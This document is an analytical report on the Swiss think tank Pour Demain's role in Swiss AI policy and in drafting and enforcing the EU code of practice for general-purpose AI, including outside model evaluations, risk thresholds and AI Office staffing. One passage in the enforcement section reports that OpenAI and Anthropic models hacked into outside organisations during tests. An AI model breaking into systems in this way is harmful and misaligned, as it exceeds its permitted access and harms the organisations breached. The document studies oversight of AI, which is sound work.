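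Business groups welcomed the 2025 decision the day it came out. In *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), the national business federation, economiesuisse, approved of keeping the existing legal framework and adapting it only in specific places. It argued that rules based on principles last longer than detailed ones, which is a fair point about a technology that changes every few months. In *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland* (2025), the Swiss Bankers Association praised rules that do not single out a technology and called for Switzerland to remain compatible with other countries.

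Pour Demain can agree with the bankers on compatibility, since it works on international rules. It disagrees with them about singling out AI, which it had already defended in its 2022 proposal. It has some common ground with Swiss companies on the value chain. Most of them buy AI rather than develop it, so if the developer has to test the model and hand over the results, a Swiss bank or insurer has less to check itself. The companies with the most to lose from Marti's demand are largely foreign.

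Rösti wants weak AI regulation, according to the headline of Schurter's early October report, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026). The report also describes growing pressure in the other direction, with National Council members from all parliamentary groups demanding that the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva focus on global AI risks. In the autumn session, Social Democrat Linda De Ventura and 14 co-signatories had filed a motion that would have the Federal Council use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, on severe risks from especially powerful AI. The Federal Council recommended rejecting the motion in November, although it shares some of the motion's concerns, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

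The motion is much closer to Pour Demain's current agenda than the bill is. It concerns the most capable models, and in August 2026, a few weeks before De Ventura filed the motion, Pour Demain was preparing for the same summit. This overlap is a good reason to look for a connection, for instance in the wording of the motion's stated reasons, but none is documented. The motion could also have come about without Pour Demain, since the risks of powerful AI were in the news almost daily by then and other groups were also working on the summit.

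### Signs of Pour Demain in official texts

OFCOM's October 2026 account does not mention Pour Demain, and the plan contains no proposal unique to it. It is unconfirmed whether the longer 2025 reports cite the think tank. A citation would show that officials had read its work, which is plausible given how often Marti met them.

The government would very probably have made its main decision, to ratify the treaty, without any think tank's help. A Swiss official chaired the committee that wrote the treaty, and Switzerland had spent two years persuading countries on several continents to accept it, so refusing to join would have been embarrassing.

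The 2027 consultation will make influence easier to trace. The government publishes the opinions it receives, so anyone could compare dated requests from Pour Demain, AlgorithmWatch CH and economiesuisse with the draft before and after the consultation.

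## The drafting of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Pour Demain took part in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lasted from September 2024 to July 2025. It got a formal right to comment on successive drafts of the code, which the EU wanted the world's largest AI companies to follow, whereas in Bern it had to find a member of parliament or an official willing to listen.

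### Why the AI Act calls for a code

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, long before technical standards on how to meet them would be ready. The Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to start writing them. Pour Demain's Jimmy Farrell and a researcher from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, wrote in a guide that they expected the standards in August 2027 or later (Farrell and Emborg, 2025).

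Article 56 of the Act fills this gap with codes of practice. Neither the Parliament nor the Council had included codes in its own version of the Act. Negotiators added them in the closed final talks, after France, Germany and Italy called in November 2023 for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of untested rules. The three governments got part of what they wanted. The duties became binding, but companies could help write the code that explains how to meet them.

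A provider that signs the code can cite it as evidence, though not conclusive proof, that it complies with the Act. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance in another way, which may take more work. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If the process had failed, the Commission could have imposed common rules, so even companies that disliked the code had a reason to take part.

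### Four groups, thirteen experts and three drafts

The AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024 and held the opening session online on 30 September, with nearly a thousand attendees from industry, civil society, universities and groups of copyright holders. Participants then joined one or more of four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and managing it within companies. Each organisation could send one representative to each working group.

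Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and required them to have no financial interest in the outcome. They worked unpaid, with support from a group of consultancies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical measures. Most of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU, so a Swiss organisation did not stand out as foreign.

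| Text | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 18 commitments in four documents, without performance indicators |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 12 commitments in three chapters |

A performance indicator, such as the number of days a company spent on a test, lets outsiders tell whether the company has kept a commitment. The chairs dropped the indicators from the third draft, in which they mainly wanted to streamline, clarify and simplify, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Simpler rules are easier to follow, but without indicators the AI Office has less to check a company against.

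Comparing one draft with the next gives only limited evidence of influence. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warns that an unchanged passage might only mean that the chairs had not yet dealt with it.

### What a seat was worth

The AI Office admitted civil society organisations to the drafting only if they were present in the EU and had a legitimate interest in the subject. Pour Demain probably could not have joined from Bern, but it had an office in Brussels by September 2024. The evidence that it took part is a joint letter from the spring of 2025, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). The letter's 16 signatories, including Pour Demain, said they were engaged in detailed argument across the code. It is not known which working groups Pour Demain joined.

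With its seat, Pour Demain could attend plenary sessions, where few participants got to speak, and send written comments on each draft. Participants commented on the first draft through an online form, in which they stated what kind of organisation they represented, which groups they sat in and which sections they wanted to comment on, according to the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024). They had two weeks to do so. For the third draft they had 19 days, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by the European consumer organisation BEUC. In two weeks, Farrell, who may still have been alone in charge of Pour Demain's EU work, could have commented well on one or two subjects or superficially on all of them.

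The chairs had 427 submissions to consider from the public consultation before the first draft. At 20 minutes each, one person would need about 140 hours to read them. The consultancies could share that work, but a short comment with wording ready to copy probably had a better chance of being used than a long essay. Farrell had probably learned to write such comments at the European Parliament.

Providers, the companies that build the models, could do all this and also met the chairs in separate workshops for each round of drafting. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) lists one such workshop and the consultation among the sources of the first draft. Providers had this extra access because Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society and others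 may support the process. They are also the only ones who can sign the code, and they know best which tests are feasible. Civil society had a workshop too, and the chairs were free to meet anyone who asked.

Still, talking to a chair is more useful than filling in a form. A company that thinks a test would take six months instead of six weeks can explain this to a chair, hear the objection and offer a shorter test. A group that mostly comments in writing has to guess the objection and wait for the next draft to see whether it guessed right.

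Providers also had bargaining power because they could refuse to sign, and a voluntary code without any major developer would have embarrassed the AI Office. The signatories of the joint letter feared that the chairs were under great pressure to shrink the code to get providers to sign. Refusing had a drawback, since companies outside the code can expect more questions from the AI Office, but civil society groups had no comparable bargaining power.

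The two sides often wanted different things. *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, gives the copyright rules as a clear example.

### What Pour Demain asked for

Pour Demain's best-documented request, made in a policy brief on evaluating models under the code, was that outside evaluators be able to examine the most capable models in depth. According to *Model Access for Evaluations*, an undated OpenMined summary, Pour Demain argued that black-box testing is insufficient and that evaluators should combine it with "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box" methods.

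Black-box testing relies only on the model's answers. White-box testing also uses the model's internals, such as its weights, the numbers it learned in training. With de facto white-box access, the evaluator sends instructions to the company's system, which can run many of the same analyses and return the results while the weights stay on the company's computers. Outside-the-box information covers everything around the model, such as how the company trained it and the results of its own tests.

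If a model refuses every question an evaluator asks about making a dangerous virus, the test shows only that the refusals work on those questions. It doesn't show whether the model could help someone make the virus if the refusals were removed. An evaluator who is also allowed to retrain the model slightly can remove them and ask again, as a thief who stole the weights could. If the answers are still useless, the result is much more reassuring.

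Companies can fairly object that anyone with access to a model's internals could leak them, and Article 55 itself requires providers to protect their models. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, published in March 2025 by Farrell and Alejandro Tlaie, an independent researcher, discusses how outsiders could carry out deeper evaluations securely. The two wanted the code to endorse such access. The brief mentioned earlier cites a project by OpenMined, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Safety Institute as one technical solution. OpenMined was pleased by the mention, so it is not a neutral judge of the brief, but the project suggests that secure remote access can work in practice.

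Other groups cared more about making outside assessment compulsory, including interface, the Berlin think tank formerly called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Its *Position Statement* supported mandatory assessment before a model's release and called this arguably the most contentious measure of the process. An independent body would review the company's risk management and run tests designed to provoke harmful output.

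Industry representatives replied that outside assessment should be voluntary because the Act allows either internal or external testing. Their reading of the law had merit, but a company that tests its own model shortly before a planned release has an incentive not to look too hard for problems. Without outside assessment, the AI Office would depend heavily on the company's own account.

Pour Demain also published a post on reporting serious incidents, which Tlaie and Farrell link to, but its recommendations could not be determined. A search found nothing by Pour Demain on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company should add safeguards or hold a model back. Pour Demain's comments on the drafts may have covered thresholds, but the search found no published copy.

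### The dispute over the third draft

The most heated argument was about which risks companies must assess. Under the third draft, every provider of a model with systemic risk would have to assess some risks, such as loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. An appendix listed others for "potential consideration", including child sexual abuse material, intimate images made or shared without consent, and several risks to fundamental rights. Providers could decide whether to assess the risks in the appendix.

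This choice would also affect companies that build on a model, such as the maker of a hiring tool. If the model's developer decided not to assess discrimination, it would have no results to pass on. Outside assessors would not look for discrimination either, because the draft limited their work to risks the developer had identified. The company making the hiring tool would have to find any bias itself.

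In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to object that they had never intended to make these assessments voluntary (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). The eight signatories were five sitting members of the European Parliament, two former members, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council during Spain's presidency. One of them, Axel Voss, later met Pour Demain to discuss copyright, the only declared meeting found for the think tank.

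The signatories argued that the drafters had confused two steps in the Act. A model first qualifies as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach. Its provider must then assess all the systemic risks it may pose, including those to fundamental rights. The signatories compared this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which works the same way for the largest online platforms. They also argued that a code cannot narrow what legislators agreed, and urged Virkkunen to reject any code that did.

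*Civil society's urgent warning* followed soon after, signed by Pour Demain, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19, The Future Society and others. The signatories set out and answered three reasons that the draft's supporters had given.

One reason was that many companies already had safety frameworks, so a code based on these would be easy to follow. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks the drafters cited failed to deal meaningfully with human rights or child sexual abuse material. This is a good reply, because a code that copies the companies' frameworks would have the same gaps.

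Supporters also argued that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models. For example, the maker of a tool that sorts job applications can test whether it treats applicants unfairly in a particular job market. The signatories answered that the Act gives model providers duties regardless of others' duties, and that bias is linked to how developers train and adjust their models. David Marti had made a similar argument about the value chain in his 2024 article on the Council of Europe convention. The signatories also cited that convention as an example of such risks being taken seriously. Pour Demain knew the convention well from observing the treaty talks, but it is unclear who suggested citing it.

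The drafters' best argument rested on the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A weak model can be as biased as a strong one, so bias hardly seems specific to high capability, whereas only a very capable model can give serious help with a biological weapon. However, the definition also includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

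*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology, relies partly on that recital. It also criticises the draft for making privacy risks optional and omitting environmental risks, although the 2025 International AI Safety Report recognises both. The recital makes it hard to believe that legislators wanted to leave these risks to the companies. But the binding text contains the phrase "specific to", and the negotiators could have chosen different words.

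The letter Pour Demain signed addressed a broader range of risks than its work on evaluations, which mattered most for dangerous capabilities. The two did not conflict, because the signatories wanted more risks on the mandatory list and did not ask the drafters to remove any.

The chairs also faced criticism from industry, which thought the same draft was too burdensome. In *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), associations of European digital companies called for a balanced and pragmatic text and argued that Europe should not miss the benefits of general-purpose AI. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, which apparently reports on the same letter, puts the number of associations at twelve. The associations called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step and complained about its reporting duties.

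### What the final code requires

The chairs finished the code ten weeks after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that members of the European Parliament had complained about late cuts. Providers had reportedly seen the final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted. By another account, the drafters consulted Parliament in every round.

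The code has three chapters and twelve commitments. The transparency and copyright chapters contain one commitment each and apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form covering matters such as the model's design, data, uses and energy consumption. It keeps the form for at least ten years and shows it on request to the AI Office or to companies that build on the model. Free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt.

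Under the copyright chapter, a provider adopts a copyright policy. Its web crawlers, which collect pages for training, must respect machine-readable refusals and avoid websites flagged for copyright infringement. The provider also takes steps against output that infringes copyright and names a contact for complaints.

The other ten commitments are in the safety and security chapter, down from 16 in the third draft. They apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, estimated at between five and fifteen companies worldwide. As Farrell and Emborg describe the chapter, a company would work roughly as follows:

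1. It writes a safety and security framework that sets out when it will test its models, which risks it will look for, how it will reduce them and who is responsible.
2. It identifies the risks of a particular model, for instance by working through scenarios and consulting experts inside and outside the company.
3. It evaluates the model and compares the results with risk tiers, leaving a safety margin.
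4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable before it continues with development or release.
5. It submits a report on the model before release and updates the report as the risks change.
6. It tracks and reports serious incidents, and keeps its safety records for at least ten years.

Risk thresholds matter in the third step. A company might decide that a model able to complete 12 of 20 realistic hacking tasks needs stronger safeguards before release. With a margin of three tasks, it would add them at nine. The margin is necessary because an attacker with more time might get more out of the model than the evaluators did. But a company that sets its threshold too high can follow every step and still release a dangerous model, so the AI Office needs to examine the numbers as well as the paperwork.

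Under a separate commitment on security against theft, a provider sets a goal specifying which attackers its protections should stop, including outside criminals and its own staff, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Other parts of the chapter cover the company's internal organisation, including protection for whistleblowers.

Serious incidents include deaths, severe harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and major security breaches such as the theft of a model's weights. A provider must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The provider must also look for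 incidents in the media, research papers and databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. These duties could produce some of the accident data that Pour Demain had found missing in Switzerland in 2022, though only for the largest models and mainly for regulators.

The dispute over fundamental rights ended in a compromise. An appendix recognises the five broad types of risk in the Act's definition, including risks to fundamental rights. But according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), its list of specified risks has only four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Of these, only manipulation has much to do with fundamental rights.

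*Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, counts fundamental-rights risks among those the code covers. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the human rights group WITNESS, calls the final version more balanced than the drafts but maintains that the private sector's interests came first. The code clearly instructs providers to test whether their models could help with cyberattacks, but gives them more room to argue that a model poses no systemic risk of discrimination.

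### Pour Demain's requests and the four texts

| Request | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code | Who else asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment not limited to risks the company selects | Assessment proposed; limits unconfirmed | Assessment included; easier to avoid than in the third draft | Assessment included; only for risks the company identified | Assessment required for some models | Co-signatories of the joint letter; interface and WITNESS wanted outside assessment generally |
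| Access beyond black-box testing for outside evaluators | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | OpenMined welcomed the brief |
| Mandatory assessment of risks to fundamental rights | At least partly included | At least partly included | Optional | Recognised as a type of risk, but not a specified one | Co-signatories, the Act's negotiators, CDT |
| Reporting of serious incidents (details of request unknown) | Included | Included | Included | First report in two to 15 days | Already required by the Act |

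Outside assessment is the hardest row to judge, because the groups that wanted it disagreed about the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the draft made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. WITNESS thought the draft moved away from making it the default. Both may be right, since the Ada Lovelace Institute was comparing the third draft with the second and WITNESS may have been thinking of the first. The final code still requires outside evaluation for some models despite industry's opposition, which is a success for all the groups that wanted it, and Pour Demain can claim at most a share.

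The request for deeper access is the most distinctive, so it is the most likely to show Pour Demain's own influence. Tlaie and Farrell's paper appeared in the same month as the third draft, so it can only have affected the final code, but the undated brief may have come earlier. Any sentence on access that first appeared after either publication would be worth tracing. Article 55 had settled the main question on incident reporting before the drafting began, so Pour Demain could at most have affected details such as the deadlines.

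Any of these matches could have other causes. The chairs, who would know, signed declarations that bar them from revealing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Pour Demain could clarify some of this sooner by publishing its comments on the drafts, as BEUC did.

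## Explaining and enforcing the EU code after July 2025

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute wrote a guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers which companies the code concerns and what happens if they ignore it. They updated the guide on 14 August 2025, twelve days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI began. The institute, which campaigns on AI risks, publishes it on its free website about the Act.

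### A guide written by campaigners

Besides summarising the code and its drafting, Farrell and Emborg explain when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this is presumed if the company uses more than a third as much computation on the change as the developer used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the limit is 10^24. A Swiss software firm that adjusts such a model with a few thousand job applications would stay far below the limit, so it wouldn't have to meet a provider's duties. A firm that doesn't know the original figure has to use a third of 10^23 as its limit, which is 30 times lower in this example, so it has good reason to ask the developer.

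According to the guide, models released from 2 August 2025 had to comply immediately, while older ones have until 2 August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. It may also formally approve the code, which would give the code "general validity" in the EU, but Farrell and Emborg thought the legal effect of this was unclear.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the website, says the site's fortnightly newsletter on the AI Act has more than 50,000 subscribers. That figure doesn't show how many people read the guide. If one subscriber in fifty did, that would be 1,000 people, about as many as attended the opening session of the drafting.

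Most of the guide is a plain summary with references to the law and guidelines, so readers can check it. Its writers' interests show more in the choice of material. The guide reports a call for far more staff at the AI Office, but not the industry's complaint that the third draft of the code was too burdensome. It names the writers' employers, but doesn't mention that Pour Demain had signed a public letter against that draft a few months earlier.

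Other guides have the same problem. Law firms that explain the Act also sell advice on complying with it, and the Commission has reason to present its own work favourably. A large company can afford to compare these guides, but a small firm or a journalist may read only the free one that comes up first in a search. A reader who checks that guide against other sources may also find the same people behind them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from the autumn of 2025, quotes the Future of Life Institute's head of EU policy on the need for more staff and discloses that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

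The guide is also a source of contacts for Pour Demain because it gives Farrell's email address for questions. If several companies ask him about the same rule, he learns which parts of the code are hard to apply, which is useful before the code's first review.

### The European Policy Centre's brief

The European Policy Centre, a much larger Brussels think tank, published an analysis of the code on 23 September 2025. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) thanks experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute for their "valuable contributions". This is better evidence of Pour Demain's role than most of what exists, because Pour Demain did not write it, but it does not show which points the experts contributed.

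Torchio and Goodger called the code an acceptable compromise. They thought the Commission had run the drafting well for the most part, but had become less open in the last few months. For the code's next review, due by 2027, they recommended:

- requiring providers to send the AI Office interim reports on a model before its release;
- restoring protections for whistleblowers;
- adding new types of risk to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, to the list of systemic risks;
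- extending the copyright rules from web crawling to other ways of collecting data, such as from connected devices.

Interim reports matter because a company may use a new model internally for months before selling it. If the model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, the AI Office may not hear of it until release. An early warning can be useful even if it is incomplete, though developers could object that an interim report describes an unfinished model and will soon be out of date.

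The two authors also wanted the Commission to hire more people and to write rules for drafting future codes, since no EU law regulates the drafting process.

Two of these points match what Pour Demain has asked for. In spring 2025 it signed a letter calling for mandatory assessment of risks such as discrimination, and it later published a report on the AI Office's staffing. Its most distinctive request, deeper access for outside evaluators, is not among the recommendations. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the code's rule that evaluators get free access to the most capable versions of a model, but evaluators could have that access and still see only the model's answers, so the rule may not provide what Pour Demain wanted.

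The brief and the guide differ on whistleblower protections. Torchio and Goodger wrote that the final code had removed them, while Farrell and Emborg listed them among its contents. The chairs probably dropped a separate commitment and kept a weaker passage elsewhere in the code. The disagreement suggests that Pour Demain's experts did not dictate the brief's content.

Torchio and Goodger also noted that companies can skip outside assessment for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. They expected few to use this exemption, because companies like to present each release as something new. This seems optimistic, since a company can advertise a model as far more capable and still tell the AI Office that it is no more dangerous.

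### Who signed the code

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

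Farrell and Emborg counted 25 signatories to the code in August 2025. Eight of them, all little-known, have since disappeared from the list, and four others, including Google, have joined. It is unclear why the eight left, but some may have discovered that they did not provide a general-purpose model.

Google agreed to sign the code, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. It acknowledged that the final text was better for innovation than the first version.

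The legal duties are the same for everyone, but the AI Office supervises signatories differently. It mainly checks whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information and have to provide more detail. If the AI Office asks how a company tests whether its models could help with cyberattacks, Google, which signed, can show that it followed the code's procedure. Meta, which didn't sign, first has to convince the office that its own procedure is adequate.

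This advantage depends on how active the AI Office is. A company that expects to hear from the office only once every few years loses little by staying outside the code.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on each other. The office can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can also make a provider's promises legally binding and close the case, as it does in competition law.

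Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €3 billion. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, or 15% of turnover, so the maximum fine can be proportionally larger for a small developer.

The second power raises the same question of access that Pour Demain had raised during the drafting. The law allows the AI Office to examine more than a model's answers, but its experts will need a secure way to do this. Farrell's paper with Alejandro Tlaie was on this subject.

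*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission, 2026) calls technical dialogues with providers the AI Office's first choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission nevertheless used the first of these powers within weeks. By 26 August, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). These requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

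At least nine of the recipients must have been non-signatories, even if every signatory received a request. That fits the Commission's warning that it would contact non-signatories more often, although confirming that it did so would require the recipients' names.

The requests followed incidents over the summer. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to a report on Euronext. The Commission would not say whether either company had received a request, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered* (2026).

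In late July Tech Policy Press quoted the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, as calling Europe's response "silence". That was a fair criticism of the Commission's public statements, but the Commission's power to compel answers had not yet taken effect. The lack of an immediate fine also means little. Christoph points out that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining similar powers over online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

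People outside the Commission can now help to start a case. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on a model and want to report its provider. The tool partly makes up for the protections that Torchio and Goodger found missing from the code, although it does not protect the people who use it. The channel suits the situation David Marti described in his work on the value chain, in which a company notices a fault that only the developer can fix.

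### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, on 19 November 2025. The Council of the EU agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and two European Parliament committees adopted theirs five days later, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The package became law before the August deadline it was meant to change.

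The package mainly delays existing rules. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent.

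The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, but it gave the AI Office more products to supervise. The office now supervises AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises OpenAI's chatbot, while national authorities still supervise a Munich firm that builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model. The change is sensible because one regulator can now trace a fault from a chatbot back to the model, but the office needs staff for the extra work.

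No public position by Pour Demain on the Omnibus turned up. It did not sign Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, in which 40 organisations urged the EU institutions in spring 2026 to reject the package. The signatories included ARTICLE 19, which had signed the 2025 letter on the code with Pour Demain. They objected to weaker oversight of high-risk systems and warned that changes proposed by Parliament would reduce protection in medical AI.

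Pour Demain would once have had a clear reason to sign, since medical AI was half the subject of its 2023 study. By 2026 it was focused on the most capable models, which the Omnibus largely left alone. That is the most likely reason it did not sign, though it may also have preferred to talk to officials privately, or nobody may have asked it to sign.

### Staff for the AI Office

Farrell and Emborg reported a call for more staff in two units of the AI Office, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. They wrote that, according to academics, civil society organisations and independent experts involved in the drafting, enforcing the code properly would take almost three times as many people in these units as in mid-2025.

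Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who later met Pour Demain, had made a similar demand in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024). He asked for more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. When he wrote it, about 30 people in the whole office worked on implementing the Act.

On 25 June 2025 more than 40 signatories, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the wider AI Office, according to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. It is unconfirmed whether Pour Demain signed.

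The figure of 200 probably referred to the two units, as it did in Voss's article, because the whole office had more than 125 staff by that autumn. If so, "almost three times" implies that the units had about 70 people in mid-2025. They had 71 a year later, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), so they would have hardly grown.

The Commission expects the two units to gain about 40 posts during 2027. These are probably the 38 extra people reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), who seemed from that article to be about to start. The units would then have about 110 people, a little over half of what Voss had wanted two years earlier.

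The AI Office has difficulty with hiring as well as money. It can hire only EU citizens, takes months to do so and pays far less than AI companies, according to Transformer. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire from almost anywhere and had about 250 staff in August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the institute does research and has no law to enforce, but Brussels also needs people to do the same kind of testing.

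Pour Demain published its own estimate, probably in early 2026. According to Christoph, its report found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. This number is smaller than Voss's, and the date is much later. Pour Demain may have been aiming at the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028, and officials can more easily defend a request for 160 posts over several years than one for 200 at once. If the units have 110 people at the end of 2027, they would need about 17 more each year to reach the target.

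The first wave of hiring cannot be attributed to the report. In November 2025 the AI Office was already planning to recruit 53 people, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, and Voss, the signatories of the June letter and the European Policy Centre had all asked for more staff. Later increases would be easier to connect with Pour Demain if the Commission or Parliament used its figure of 160 or its method of calculation.

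A search found no other Brussels publication by Pour Demain from 2026. Much of its work on enforcing the code probably takes place in meetings with officials. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, cited the staffing report in the American legal publication Lawfare three months before the enforcement powers began.
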